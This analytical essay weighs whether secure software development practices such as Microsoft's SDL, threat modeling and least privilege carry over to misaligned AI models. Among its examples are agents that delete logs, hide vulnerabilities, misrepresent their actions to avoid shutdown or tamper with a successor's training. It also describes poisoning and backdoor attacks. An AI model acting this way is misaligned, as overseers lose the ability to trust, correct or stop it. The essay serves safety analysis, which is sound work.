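# Whether Secure Software Development Practices Transfer to Risks from Misaligned AI Models

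## Secure software development and misaligned models: what is being compared

Secure software development is the practice of looking for security flaws at every stage of building a program, instead of waiting for customers or attackers to find them. Companies organize this work in a secure development lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each stage, from setting requirements to responding to flaws found after release. The best-known SDL is Microsoft's, which dates from the early 2000s. A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can acquire those aims during training without a programmer or intruder introducing them, even if all the surrounding code works as designed. Whether the methods that reduced security flaws can also find or prevent misalignment is disputed.

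Part of the dispute is about how much of an AI product is ordinary software. Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) advises heads of security that data leakage and access are the same concerns they know from other programs. It recommends giving an AI agent (a model that takes actions through software tools) its own identity and only the access its task needs, a rule engineers call least privilege. *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, also from Microsoft, says that security analysis was developed for deterministic software, with known code paths and fairly stable ways of failing, and that AI systems break many of those assumptions. It concedes that no team can foresee every emergent behavior, and recommends limiting the damage a failure can do. The two positions are compatible, since the first mostly concerns the system around the model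 and the second the model itself. It is still unclear how much of the risk lies in each.

When Microsoft (2026) extended its SDL to AI, most of the threats it listed came from attackers. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model should treat as data. Microsoft also describes a fault inside a model, where a poisoned authentication model accepts a picture of a raccoon with a monocle as proof of identity, but an attacker caused that fault by tampering with the training data. Microsoft's announcement also covers shutdown mechanisms, which would be useful whatever caused the system to go wrong.

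Testing is the other difficulty. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition, or suspicion, that it is being tested. Security testing largely assumes that the flaws it looks for cannot detect a test, which is true of coding errors.

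### The Microsoft process

In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, struck Microsoft products, and some customers began to reconsider using the company's web server, Internet Information Services. CyBOK's *Secure Software Lifecycle* recounts that the research firm Gartner, which seldom warns against specific products, advised its clients to stop using the server. Microsoft already had a small group of security specialists who worked with individual development teams. One of them, Michael Howard, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but could not scale. In autumn 2001 the company halted development of .NET, its new programming platform, trained everyone on the project in security and had them look for bugs.

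On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. He wrote that when choosing between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security", and that this principle should apply at every stage of development for every kind of software. The Register reproduced the full text in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002).

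The first result was a series of "security pushes" in early 2002. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) says that in these pushes, product teams compressed into a short period work that they should have spread over the whole project. Microsoft then turned the pushes into a standing process and made it mandatory in 2004 for software that handled personal data, ran in organizations or connected to a network. Games for very young children were exempt, provided they did not weaken the computer they ran on.

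Microsoft's documentation describes five numbered phases, with training before them and response after. The tasks below come mainly from a simplified guide by Microsoft (2010), which lists sixteen mandatory activities.

1. Training: every developer, tester and program manager takes at least one security class a year.
2. Requirements: the team sets a "bug bar", for instance that the product may not ship with any known vulnerability rated critical or important. It may not relax the bar later.
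3. Design: the team examines the planned design for threats and decides on countermeasures, before anyone has written the code.
4. Implementation: developers run static analysis, in which a tool scans the source code for dangerous patterns without executing it.
5. Verification: testers carry out fuzz testing, feeding the program malformed or random data to make it fail.
6. Release: a security advisor from outside the project team conducts a final review of the threat models, the tool output and any exceptions the team has requested.
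7. Response: after a report of a new vulnerability, the company investigates, issues an update where needed and works out which part of the process let the flaw through.

The sixth step is a release review, a check before launch that can delay or stop a product. Under Microsoft's rules, if the team has not met the requirements and cannot reach a compromise with the advisor, the product cannot ship until the team fixes the problem or top management makes the decision. Lipner and Howard called it infeasible for the review to find every remaining flaw. They also saw good reasons to believe that no development process would ever produce software free of vulnerabilities.

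The process targets vulnerability classes as well as single flaws. A vulnerability class is a family of flaws with one cause, which engineers can search for or prevent together. One example is the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. Once engineers understand the cause, they can ban the unsafe functions that lead to it, configure a scanning tool to detect the pattern and check old code for other cases. If the final review finds a pattern of vulnerabilities, Lipner and Howard want the team to return to the earlier phase that should have caught them, not just patch what the reviewers found. The list of requirements also changes. Microsoft reported that in 2023 it added six requirements, retired six and made major changes to nineteen.

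### Threat modeling and privacy by design

The design-stage task is called threat modeling, which means examining a system's design to list what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. Lipner and Howard report that Microsoft's central security team ranked it above every other part of the SDL. For each component, a team identifies the assets the component manages and the interfaces through which someone could reach them, then estimates the possible harm and chooses countermeasures.

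Four questions now organize most of this work. Adam Shostack, who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, developed them between 2006 and 2014, and explains the wording in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). The first is "What are we working on?", which a team usually answers with a diagram of how data moves through the system. Next comes "What can go wrong?" Some teams work through STRIDE here, Microsoft's checklist of six threat types (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege), though Shostack kept the question broad so that people who know no checklist can answer it. To the third, "What are we going to do about it?", a team may reply that it will reduce the risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to someone else. The fourth is "Did we do a good job?" A group of practitioners softened this to "a good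 enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*

Recall and precision make the fourth question more specific. Recall is the share of the real problems that a method finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. A team that lists every problem it can imagine may have high recall but low precision, and its developers will soon stop reading the list.

The four questions do not assume an attacker, and Shostack applies them even to crossing a busy street. Threat modeling is narrower in practice. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed thirteen security staff at seven large organizations. They found no consensus on what threat modeling entails, but participants spoke mainly of threats, vulnerabilities and assets to protect, and some spoke of knowing one's enemy. Safety engineers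 have a separate tradition, hazard analysis, that also covers failures without an attacker. They start from the harms and ask how the system could cause them, whether or not someone attacks it.

Privacy by design requires developers to build privacy protection into a system from the start and make it the default, so that users are protected without having to do anything. Seven published principles and European data protection law now set out the idea in detail, but Microsoft's process already put much of it into practice. In his memo, Gates said users should control how companies use their data, and he told staff to fix a feature's privacy risk before anything else. Under Microsoft's 2010 guide, a team rates each product's privacy risk at the outset. Software that stores or transfers personally identifiable information gets the highest of three risk ratings, and a privacy advisor must certify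 it before it can ship. Like the security tasks, privacy by design assumes that people can state in advance what the system should and should not do with the data.

### Behavior that nobody wrote

In conventional software, a programmer writes the instructions, and a flaw is usually something the programmer wrote or left out. A machine-learning developer instead chooses a family of possible functions, training data or a simulated environment, and a way of scoring performance. Many adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine which function in the family the model computes, and a training algorithm changes them until the score is high. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for the model's actions.

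Many different functions can earn the same high score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two possible parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, whose functions both perform well on the training data but behave differently on other data. The score cannot distinguish between these functions, so which one the developer gets depends on the model's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions before others, and on chance, such as the random values used to start training.

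Goal misgeneralization is one way a model can be misaligned. The model keeps its skills in new situations but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. Other researchers drew the underlying distinction in 2019, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; final version presented in 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known of these uses a simple video game.

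### The coin experiment

Researchers had built the game, CoinRun, to measure how well trained agents handle levels they have not seen. As described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles, which kill it on contact, to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward comes from collecting the coin.

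Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play this game from the pixels on the screen. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Software generated the levels automatically, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a few of them, but in every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent learned to reach it reliably. In the test, the researchers changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

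The reward was correct, since it had always been for getting the coin. But getting the coin and going right had led to the same behavior in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. To test whether the agent was instead heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers built levels where it could pass through that wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

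Another result shows why it is hard to infer a goal by inspecting the network. The training method used an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, so an engineer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

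In a later version of the test, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. An agent can get the coin by accident, because a coin in a random place often lies on the way to the right. The remaining difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at staying alive, so a tester who counted only coins could easily have concluded that it passed the test. Langosco and colleagues had allowed for accidental collection by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

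The agent learned the intended goal far more often when the coin was placed randomly in only 2 percent of the training levels, and more variety helped further. This fix requires little change to training, but developers would think to use it only if they already suspected that the coin's position matters.

Shah and colleagues found similar behavior in other systems. In one game, an agent earned points for collecting apples but none for collecting shields, which protected it from monsters. It had trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, and in longer ones it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The reward here was enough to tell the two goals apart, but the agent still learned the wrong one. The researchers also gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the computer first asked for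 the missing values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" These toy cases show that the mechanism exists but give little evidence of how often it operates in large commercial models. The definition also doesn't require a model to have desires. Shah and colleagues use "goal" to mean a task that the model's behavior is consistent with performing.

### Reward hacking and deceptive behavior

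In reward hacking, a model earns reward in training in a way its designers did not want. For example, a coding model rewarded for passing tests might learn to write programs that recognize the tests instead of solving the problem. The model scores well because the scoring rule has a gap, which a developer might spot by reading the rule carefully. The coin agent's rule was correct, and the agent scored badly under it once the coin had moved, so reading the rule would not have revealed the problem.

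Deceptive behavior means that a model acts or speaks to give its overseers a false picture of what it does or aims to do. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines the wider phenomenon by its effects, without requiring intention. A signal from an AI system counts as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief at odds with the system's own, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits or could benefit the system. This excludes hallucination, in which a model makes false or unfounded statements but gains nothing from the listener's response. The definition avoids an argument about machine minds, but an observer must still be able to tell what the system's objectives are to judge whether it benefits. Chen and colleagues count both flawed rewards and goal misgeneralization among the sources of deceptive behavior, so a single model could show all three.

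### A vulnerability and a wrong goal side by side

The table takes a buffer overrun as the typical software vulnerability and the coin agent's "go right" as the wrongly learned goal.

| | Software vulnerability | Wrongly learned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the fault sit? | In particular lines of source code | In the network's parameters, which training set and no programmer wrote |
| Who triggers it? | Usually an attacker, with specially prepared input | Nobody need intend it; a situation unlike those in training is enough |
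| Is there a specification it violates? | Yes, the design specification or a coding rule | The reward was correct, and the agent met it throughout training; the violation appears when the coin moves |
| How do people find it? | Static analysis, fuzz testing, code review, reports from outside | By running the agent in altered levels, if someone thinks of the right alteration |
| How do people repair it? | They correct the code, issue an update and search for others of the same class | They train the agent on more varied levels and test again |

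## The case that secure development practices carry over

People who expect secure development to help against misalignment base their case on how developers plan, what access a model has, who can tamper with it and how companies treat bad news. Their case does not require a wrongly learned goal to resemble a buffer overrun, and the two have little in common. Few of these people accept every part of the case, and one of its clearest advocates doubts much of it.

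### Planning for failure

A security specialist who writes under the name elspood has attacked and defended computer systems professionally since 2000, and used to teach developers that "security doesn't happen by accident". In *Security Mindset* (2022), elspood applies this rule to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The argument is that a system will fail in any way nobody designed it to withstand, and that most developers do not think about failures unless something makes them. From this, elspood concludes that AI developers must plan for as many failures as they can imagine, even though they will never list them all.

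The claim that a failure nobody planned for will always happen is too strong if taken literally, and elspood acknowledges that a developer can get lucky. A weaker version is enough for the argument, and it fits machine learning well. For example, nobody had designed the CoinRun training levels to separate getting the coin from going right, and the agent learned to go right.

To make developers think about failure, elspood asked for at least three "abuser stories" with every user story (a short description of something a user wants to do). For example, a shopper might order 2⁶⁴ + 1 items (too many for a 64-bit counter), pay minus $100 or type program code into the order details. An AI team could instead ask for three ways a model might earn its reward without doing what the team wants. For CoinRun, "it always runs right" is a plausible answer, though it is easier to think of in hindsight.

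Lists of failures have limits, as elspood found when testing the same organization's website every year. Each time, the site had the same cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser. The organization kept writing filters against last year's attack instead of encoding the text correctly before displaying it, which would have solved the whole problem. Even so, elspood recommends making such lists, because the software industry needed many examples before most engineers understood the right fix. AI developers may not get many examples, because in elspood's view the first real failure of a very capable system could well kill everyone.

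After years of looking for ways to make whole classes of vulnerability impossible, elspood had scalable solutions for only about 80 percent of web application flaws. Buffer overruns, for instance, disappeared from web applications because developers lost direct access to memory management. Most AI researchers would probably not accept comparable limits on what they can build. In the comment thread *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, elspood called alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" to software security. The post therefore supports carrying over a way of thinking much more than it supports carrying over the SDL's tools.

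In the same thread, elspood and a commenter agreed that although no checker can reliably judge every possible program, engineers can probably design systems that a machine can check for the qualities they want, if someone can define those qualities formally. When those qualities concern a model's goals, defining them formally is the hard part.

### Limiting damage without a diagnosis

An AI agent acts through the accounts, tools and networks that people connect it to. If engineers restrict that access with controls outside the model, the restrictions should hold whether the model misread an instruction, was manipulated by an attacker or pursued a goal of its own.

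Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom take roughly this position in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and want organizations to manage them within existing security frameworks. The security risks they list include goal misalignment, such as an agent that disables security updates because it must keep a server running without interruption, and deceptive behavior, such as an agent that conceals a vulnerability it has found. The agencies recommend giving agents minimal permissions, isolating them, making them stop and ask a person in uncertain situations, and keeping earlier versions that staff can restore.

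In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. It could not have done so without write access to them. The same restriction would have worked if there had been no malicious employee and the agent had instead learned in training that deleting logs frees disk space and earns reward.

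In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the incident as an example of goal misalignment. A booking system that enforced the gym's time limit and stopped customers from changing each other's places would probably have prevented both actions, whatever led the assistant to try them.

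NIST, the US standards agency, also treats misalignment as a security matter. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists models that nobody has compromised but that "pursue misaligned objectives" alongside poisoned data and deliberate backdoors. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reviewed the replies in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* and found widespread agreement that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant to agents but need adaptation. The replies show what practitioners believe, which is weaker evidence than a measurement of how well the principles work.

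The restrictions also have to work, and in several incidents in 2026 agents got past them. Even restrictions that work make an agent less useful. The six agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad access. AI companies that want agents to write their code and help build the next model cannot fully follow that advice.

### Poisoned data and tampered weights

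A model's aims come from its training and are stored in its parameters, or weights. Anyone who can change the training data or the weights may therefore be able to change the aims. Controlling who can alter a file and detecting changes to it are old security problems.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how such an attack could work. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and allowed users to bypass the model's safety restrictions. In another study the paper cites, 250 malicious documents were enough to give models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior activated by a trigger. In the long run, Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a "secret loyalty", where an attacker trains a model to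 pursue the attacker's interests in all kinds of situations without any trigger. From its developers' point of view, such a model would be misaligned, and it would differ from the coin agent only in that someone wanted it to have those aims.

Ordinary security measures work better against some of these attacks than others. If an attacker swaps the weights for a poisoned set, a checksum (a short code computed from a file, which changes when the file does) can reveal the swap. Poisoned data can be much harder to find. A language model could not filter out the poisoned examples from an attack called Phantom Transfer, even when researchers gave it an exact description of how the poisoning worked.

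Banerjee and Aarne also include misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers, because an agent that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training to pass on its own aims. Restricting who can change a training run would then help protect a company from its own models as well as from spies, including models whose misalignment no person caused.

Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) provide a detailed list of such rules in *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, published by the research organization RAND. The guide has four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sorts security measures into fifteen families, eleven of which apply at every stage, and ranks individual measures by how much they might reduce the threats on two published lists. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that only authorized staff be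 able to start or modify training and that companies vet their data suppliers. RAND also recommends that developers isolate the computers used for training, monitor the training loss (a measure of the model's error) for anomalies that could indicate poisoning, and check the test data for tampering before release.

Every threat that RAND lists for training and evaluation is an attack or a security weakness, so the list leaves out wrong goals that a model learns from sound data. The coin agent learned a wrong goal, but it would have passed the integrity checks. Its training levels were the ones the researchers intended, and a checksum would have confirmed that nobody had changed its weights.

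### Making people look

People who find a fault often have to fix it, delay a launch or explain it to a manager. If looking is optional, they have reasons to look less hard or to dismiss what they find. A fixed process removes some of that choice by stating in advance who must look, when, and what counts as a resolved problem. This argument applies to any kind of fault, and a company that has spent heavily on training a model has an obvious reason to avoid bad news about it.

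The evidence from software is mostly practitioners' experience. The most reliable predictor elspood found of an organization's rate of security defects was how strongly its leaders supported security work, including through incentives. One company threatened to fire any developer who closed a security defect without fixing it. Bonuses for leaders with low defect rates also helped, according to elspood, but such a bonus could equally reward a manager for not looking for defects. This risk is a good reason to have outsiders do some of the checking, as Microsoft does in its final review.

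Even elspood doubts that companies will pay for this work unless failures hurt them. The retailer TJX had one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon recovered. Elspood proposes bounties for finding weaknesses in AI safety plans. A commenter in the same discussion had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their mind about their alignment ideas, but nobody had taken up the offer. At least one reader hadn't known about the offer, and elspood thought a public program with a leaderboard would attract more people.

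### Microsoft's SDL for AI

Microsoft acted on much of this case in February 2026, when it extended its SDL to AI. Conventional software has trust boundaries, where a program checks data instead of assuming it is safe. Microsoft says AI systems collapse these boundaries because prompts, plugins, retrieved documents, stored memory and model updates can all bring in unsafe instructions. It also says new models and tools arrive faster than traditional reviews can handle, which leaves less time for testing.

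Microsoft wants training data and weights to have the same protection as source code. It brings in specialists in business processes and user experience, which the older SDL did not cover. Because AI products behave variably, it gives teams adaptable guidance with examples of good practice, and warns against mechanically checking off a list. This fits poorly with the argument for a fixed process, since a team that can adapt a requirement can also weaken it, whereas under the 2010 guide a team could not relax its bug bar.

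The announcement names six areas of work:

- **Threat modeling for AI:** identifying threats and countermeasures that are specific to AI.
- **Observability:** making the system's behavior visible enough for staff to detect risks early.
- **Memory protections:** safeguarding sensitive data that an AI system keeps.
- **Agent identity and access:** giving agents identities, with permissions that depend on their roles.
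- **Model publishing:** setting up a process for releasing and managing models.
- **Shutdown mechanisms:** making sure that staff can stop a system safely when something goes wrong.

Microsoft gave each area one line and promised practical guidance in the following months, so the list shows its priorities but no results yet. Agent identity could matter a lot for misalignment. If ten agents share an account, the logs may not show which of them deleted a file, and staff who block the account stop all ten. If each agent has its own identity, staff can trace the deletion and block only the agent responsible. A shutdown mechanism is useful only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown, and they recommend isolation that prevents the agents from writing to the logs.

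### Assets, impact and likelihood

In its guide to threat modeling AI applications, from the same month, Microsoft tells teams to start with assets, the things they want to protect, before they think about attacks. These include users' safety and trust, private data and the integrity of an agent's actions. Naming them should lead a team to ask what the system must never do. This order helps with misalignment because a team that starts from attackers has little to write down when there is no attacker. If it starts instead from "we must not lose the customer records", it can consider every way of losing them, much as safety engineers do in hazard analysis.

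Risk managers traditionally multiply a risk's impact by its likelihood to decide how much attention it deserves. Microsoft argues that this does not work for systems that operate on a massive scale. Suppose a service handles 3 billion interactions a day and a harmful behavior occurs in one in a million:

3,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 3,000 harmful interactions a day

That is about 1.1 million a year. In a service with 1,000 interactions a day, the same behavior would appear about once every 1,000 days. More traffic increases every kind of failure in proportion, so their ranking stays the same. The danger is that people mistake a tiny chance per interaction for a tiny chance that the failure will ever happen. Testing can reinforce this mistake. If each interaction has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing the behavior, a test of 10,000 interactions has only about a 1 percent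 chance of showing it. The team would need to test about 3 million interactions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

Microsoft therefore uses impact to set priorities and likelihood only to choose the response. Frequent failures need automated controls, while people can review rare but severe ones. Every threat needs a response plan, and Microsoft considers it a warning sign when there is pressure to dismiss a severe risk as "unlikely". But at the scale in the example, reviewing even rare failures would take a lot of work. If each case took five minutes, 3,000 cases a day would take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight hours each. If only one alert in ten were real, there would be 30,000 alerts to review each day, which would take more than 300 people.

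A wrongly learned goal is another reason to distrust likelihoods. The calculation assumes a stable rate, but a rate measured under one set of conditions may not hold under another. The coin agent's goal, for example, caused no visible trouble until the coin moved. But ranking by impact alone gives developers little basis for deciding which risk to work on first, because they can imagine a catastrophe for almost any capable agent.

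### Accidents and their causes

Microsoft asks teams to model accidents as well as attacks, and describes three common patterns. Users may overestimate the system's intelligence, use its output for something its designers did not intend, or accept wrong answers because the design makes errors hard to spot. All three are mistakes by users rather than goals held by the model, so a team could work through them without asking what the model had learned in training. In a shorter practice page, *Complete AI threat modeling*, Microsoft tells teams to base their misuse scenarios on "adversarial intent".

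A defender of the guide can reply that its architectural measures apply whatever causes a harmful action. Microsoft recommends least privilege, lists of permitted sources and calls, human approval for irreversible actions, and checks on outputs before data leaves the system. An agent that tried to delete a database because it had learned the wrong goal would need the same approval as one tricked by an attacker. Other measures Microsoft recommends, such as marking external text as untrusted, help mainly against attackers.

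This focus on limiting damage is less of a break with traditional threat modeling than Microsoft claims. Microsoft says the traditional approach assumes that teams can mitigate risks completely, but Lipner and Howard never expected their process to remove every flaw. This strengthens the case for transfer, because security engineers were already used to planning for faults they had not found.

Least privilege works best when a harmful action requires access that the agent doesn't need, and less well when the agent can cause harm with the access its job requires. A coding agent has to be able to write code, so least privilege cannot stop it from writing code with a subtle flaw, and the person who approves the change may not notice it.

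## The case that they do not, and the view that only part does

Some critics think secure development practices are too weak to deal with misalignment, because the model being developed may itself be the opponent. Others think security is the wrong field to learn from, because there is no opponent while a model is in training. A third group accepts the practices for the software around a model but not for the training that forms its goals.

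### Too weak for the problem

A security reviewer can compare code with a specification, but nobody has written a usable specification of the goal a capable model should have. If a model's goal is wrong, there is no faulty line of code to find. The model may also undermine a test by behaving well until the test ends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early version of this argument in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue between a security professional and a philanthropist. It begins with how rare a dangerous input can be. A program that accepts one kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is one of these is

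10¹⁰⁰ / 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁻²³⁰⁰

At a billion random inputs a second, the program would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average to fail, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. An attacker who understands the program may still find a bad input quickly. Yudkowsky attributes this more to the search than to the attacker's hostility. Anything that selects systematically for certain outcomes can reach states that random use never would. Training selects systematically for parameters that earn a high score, so by the same reasoning it can find gaps in a scoring rule that casual checking would miss.

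Yudkowsky distinguishes two levels of skill. Engineers with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block them. To protect a file of passwords, they encrypt it and hide the key, then perhaps encrypt that key and hide a second one. An attacker who can read the whole disk gets past all these layers at once. A better engineer stores only a one-way hash of each password, which is easy to calculate from the password but impractical to reverse. The computer can still check passwords, and security no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

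Much threat modeling is of the first kind, but the SDL also includes some of the second. When Microsoft banned the functions that cause buffer overruns, it no longer had to rely on every programmer to use them correctly. It is hard to think of an equivalent ban for goals that a model has learned wrongly.

Yudkowsky suggests that an advanced AI system should suspend itself once it has improved by more than a set amount, and should use a new capability only after an operator approves it. Neither measure requires anyone to guess how fast the system will improve. They resemble the approvals that Microsoft recommends for irreversible actions, but Yudkowsky doesn't want developers to rely on such barriers. He argues that if a model would hurt people as soon as it could, its developers should build a different model, and the SDL has no task for doing so.

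He also praises the makers of the OpenBSD operating system for treating any bug that could crash it as a critical security hole. Such a bug shows that they misunderstood their own code, even if no attacker could exploit it. AI developers would find this rule very hard to follow because they understand their models far less well and see odd behavior all the time.

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky argues that a team with a simple product can look up good practice, but a team building something new has to invent its own. That team cannot add robustness at the end or rely on an adviser who has to win an argument over every change. The security professional in the dialogue wants three experienced specialists with high authority, one of them a co-founder. She expects the work to take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Microsoft's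 security advisers have more power than the dialogue's adviser because they can hold up a release, but they also come from outside the project.

The sequel's title refers to how the benefit of good advice depends on a project's starting odds. If the odds against a project are 1,000,000 to 1 and good advice improves them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, the chance of success rises only from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent. For a project that starts with a 15 percent chance, the same fivefold improvement would raise it to about 47 percent. The value of adding a security process to an AI project would therefore depend on how close the project is to being safe. Yudkowsky's figures are illustrations, and neither dialogue includes data on how much safer products became when companies followed such advice.

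### What NIST's guidance leaves out

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a list of practices comparable to an SDL. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts the framework to large general-purpose models. The paper covers data collection, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, but not deployment.

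Several of their recommendations protect the things that shape a model's goals. Developers should monitor training data for changes and consider preventing all human access to the weights. They should also keep reward models, which score another model's output during training, separate from that model and its data. Like RAND's integrity checks, these measures do not show whether the developers chose the right data and scoring rule.

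Booth and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the framework and their additions "only address cybersecurity risk management" and referring readers to other NIST documents for other kinds of risk. They also explain that secure development can be difficult even within cybersecurity. Engineers can track and reproduce the source code that defines a model's structure, but the final weights exist only after training, and it is hard to keep track of everything that went into them. They advise applying secure practices fully where possible, going as far as possible elsewhere, and documenting what the practices do not cover. A company that did this thoroughly would list the model's goals among the things its security process cannot verify.

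NIST does not appear to have revised this guidance since July 2024, though it did begin to update the parent framework. The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) adds practices for improving the process over time and for delivering reliable updates. NIST aimed to finish that version by March 31, 2026, but in mid-April its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed version 1.1 and the 2024 AI guidance as final.

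When NIST updated its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, it still planned to draw on the 2024 guidance. ("Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order in September had told federal agencies to change the term.) The project is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, the traditional aims of security. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, which again starts from an attacker.

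### Ten years of adversarial machine learning

Security researchers had already spent a decade trying to make one kind of model robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini (2024) presented that work to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. In his example, a model identified a photograph of a cat with 88 percent confidence. After changes to the pixels that people could barely see, it labeled the photograph guacamole with 99 percent confidence.

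The attack uses the same mathematics as training. In gradient descent, a training program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker makes the same calculation for each pixel instead, then changes the pixels to increase the error. Anyone who can train an image model can therefore attack it automatically. Carlini contrasts this with compiled C++ programs, where people have to hunt for bugs one by one. Because attacks on image models can be automated, defenses for them should have been unusually easy to check.

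Even so, researchers kept publishing defenses that did not work. Carlini took one from a leading security conference that classified 92 percent of ordinary images correctly. When he ran the attack supplied with it, accuracy rose to 100 percent on the sample, a sign that the attack was faulty. He changed one character to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 5 percent. The best defenses improved steadily until 2020 but made little progress in the next four years. By then researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem.

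Carlini expects alignment to be harder than defending image models. With images, everyone knows that the right answer is the original label. To test a language model in the same way, a researcher would need a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever the model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. The function would also have to change smoothly between the two so that it could guide an automated search. Text makes this more difficult because words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts. When asked whether text might be easier to defend because there are fewer possible inputs, Carlini agreed that it might, but said nobody would be able to tell. He could judge a defense for an image model in two days, but did not think anyone could do that for a language model.

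A decade of broken defenses gives little indication of how often training, with no attacker involved, produces a wrong goal. Carlini argues that if a determined adversary cannot make a model deceive its user, the model will not do so by chance. That is reasonable, but the reverse does not hold, because an adversary who succeeds has shown only that a bad input exists, and that input may be vanishingly rare. In Yudkowsky's kilobyte example, the attacker can succeed where random use never would. Carlini advised alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples.

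### Training without an opponent

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope criticized Yudkowsky's analogy to security. His main point was that training does not adapt to defeat a safeguard the way attackers do. A security measure that stops 99 percent of new attacks will soon stop almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. But the laws that govern training will not change to defeat a technique that gives a model good values 99 percent of the time, so Pope considered such a technique very close to a full solution.

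That depends on whether developers can recognize the other 1 percent. If they can, they can discard the failed model and train another. If they cannot, and failures are independent, a company that trains 100 models has about a 63 percent chance of producing at least one undetected failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

Pope also argued that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from security to be a good guide. Researchers can often swap neighboring layers of a model with little loss of performance. They can also train copies of a model on different tasks and add the resulting changes together to get a model that is good at several of them. Comparable changes to a cryptographic protocol would usually ruin it. Models also often become more robust as they get bigger, which is rarely true of programs.

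Pope also thought a model could have good values without withstanding every possible input. Torture or exhaustion could make a decent person act badly, but people try to stay out of such situations. He thought developers could more easily train a model to avoid corrupting inputs than to be immune to them.

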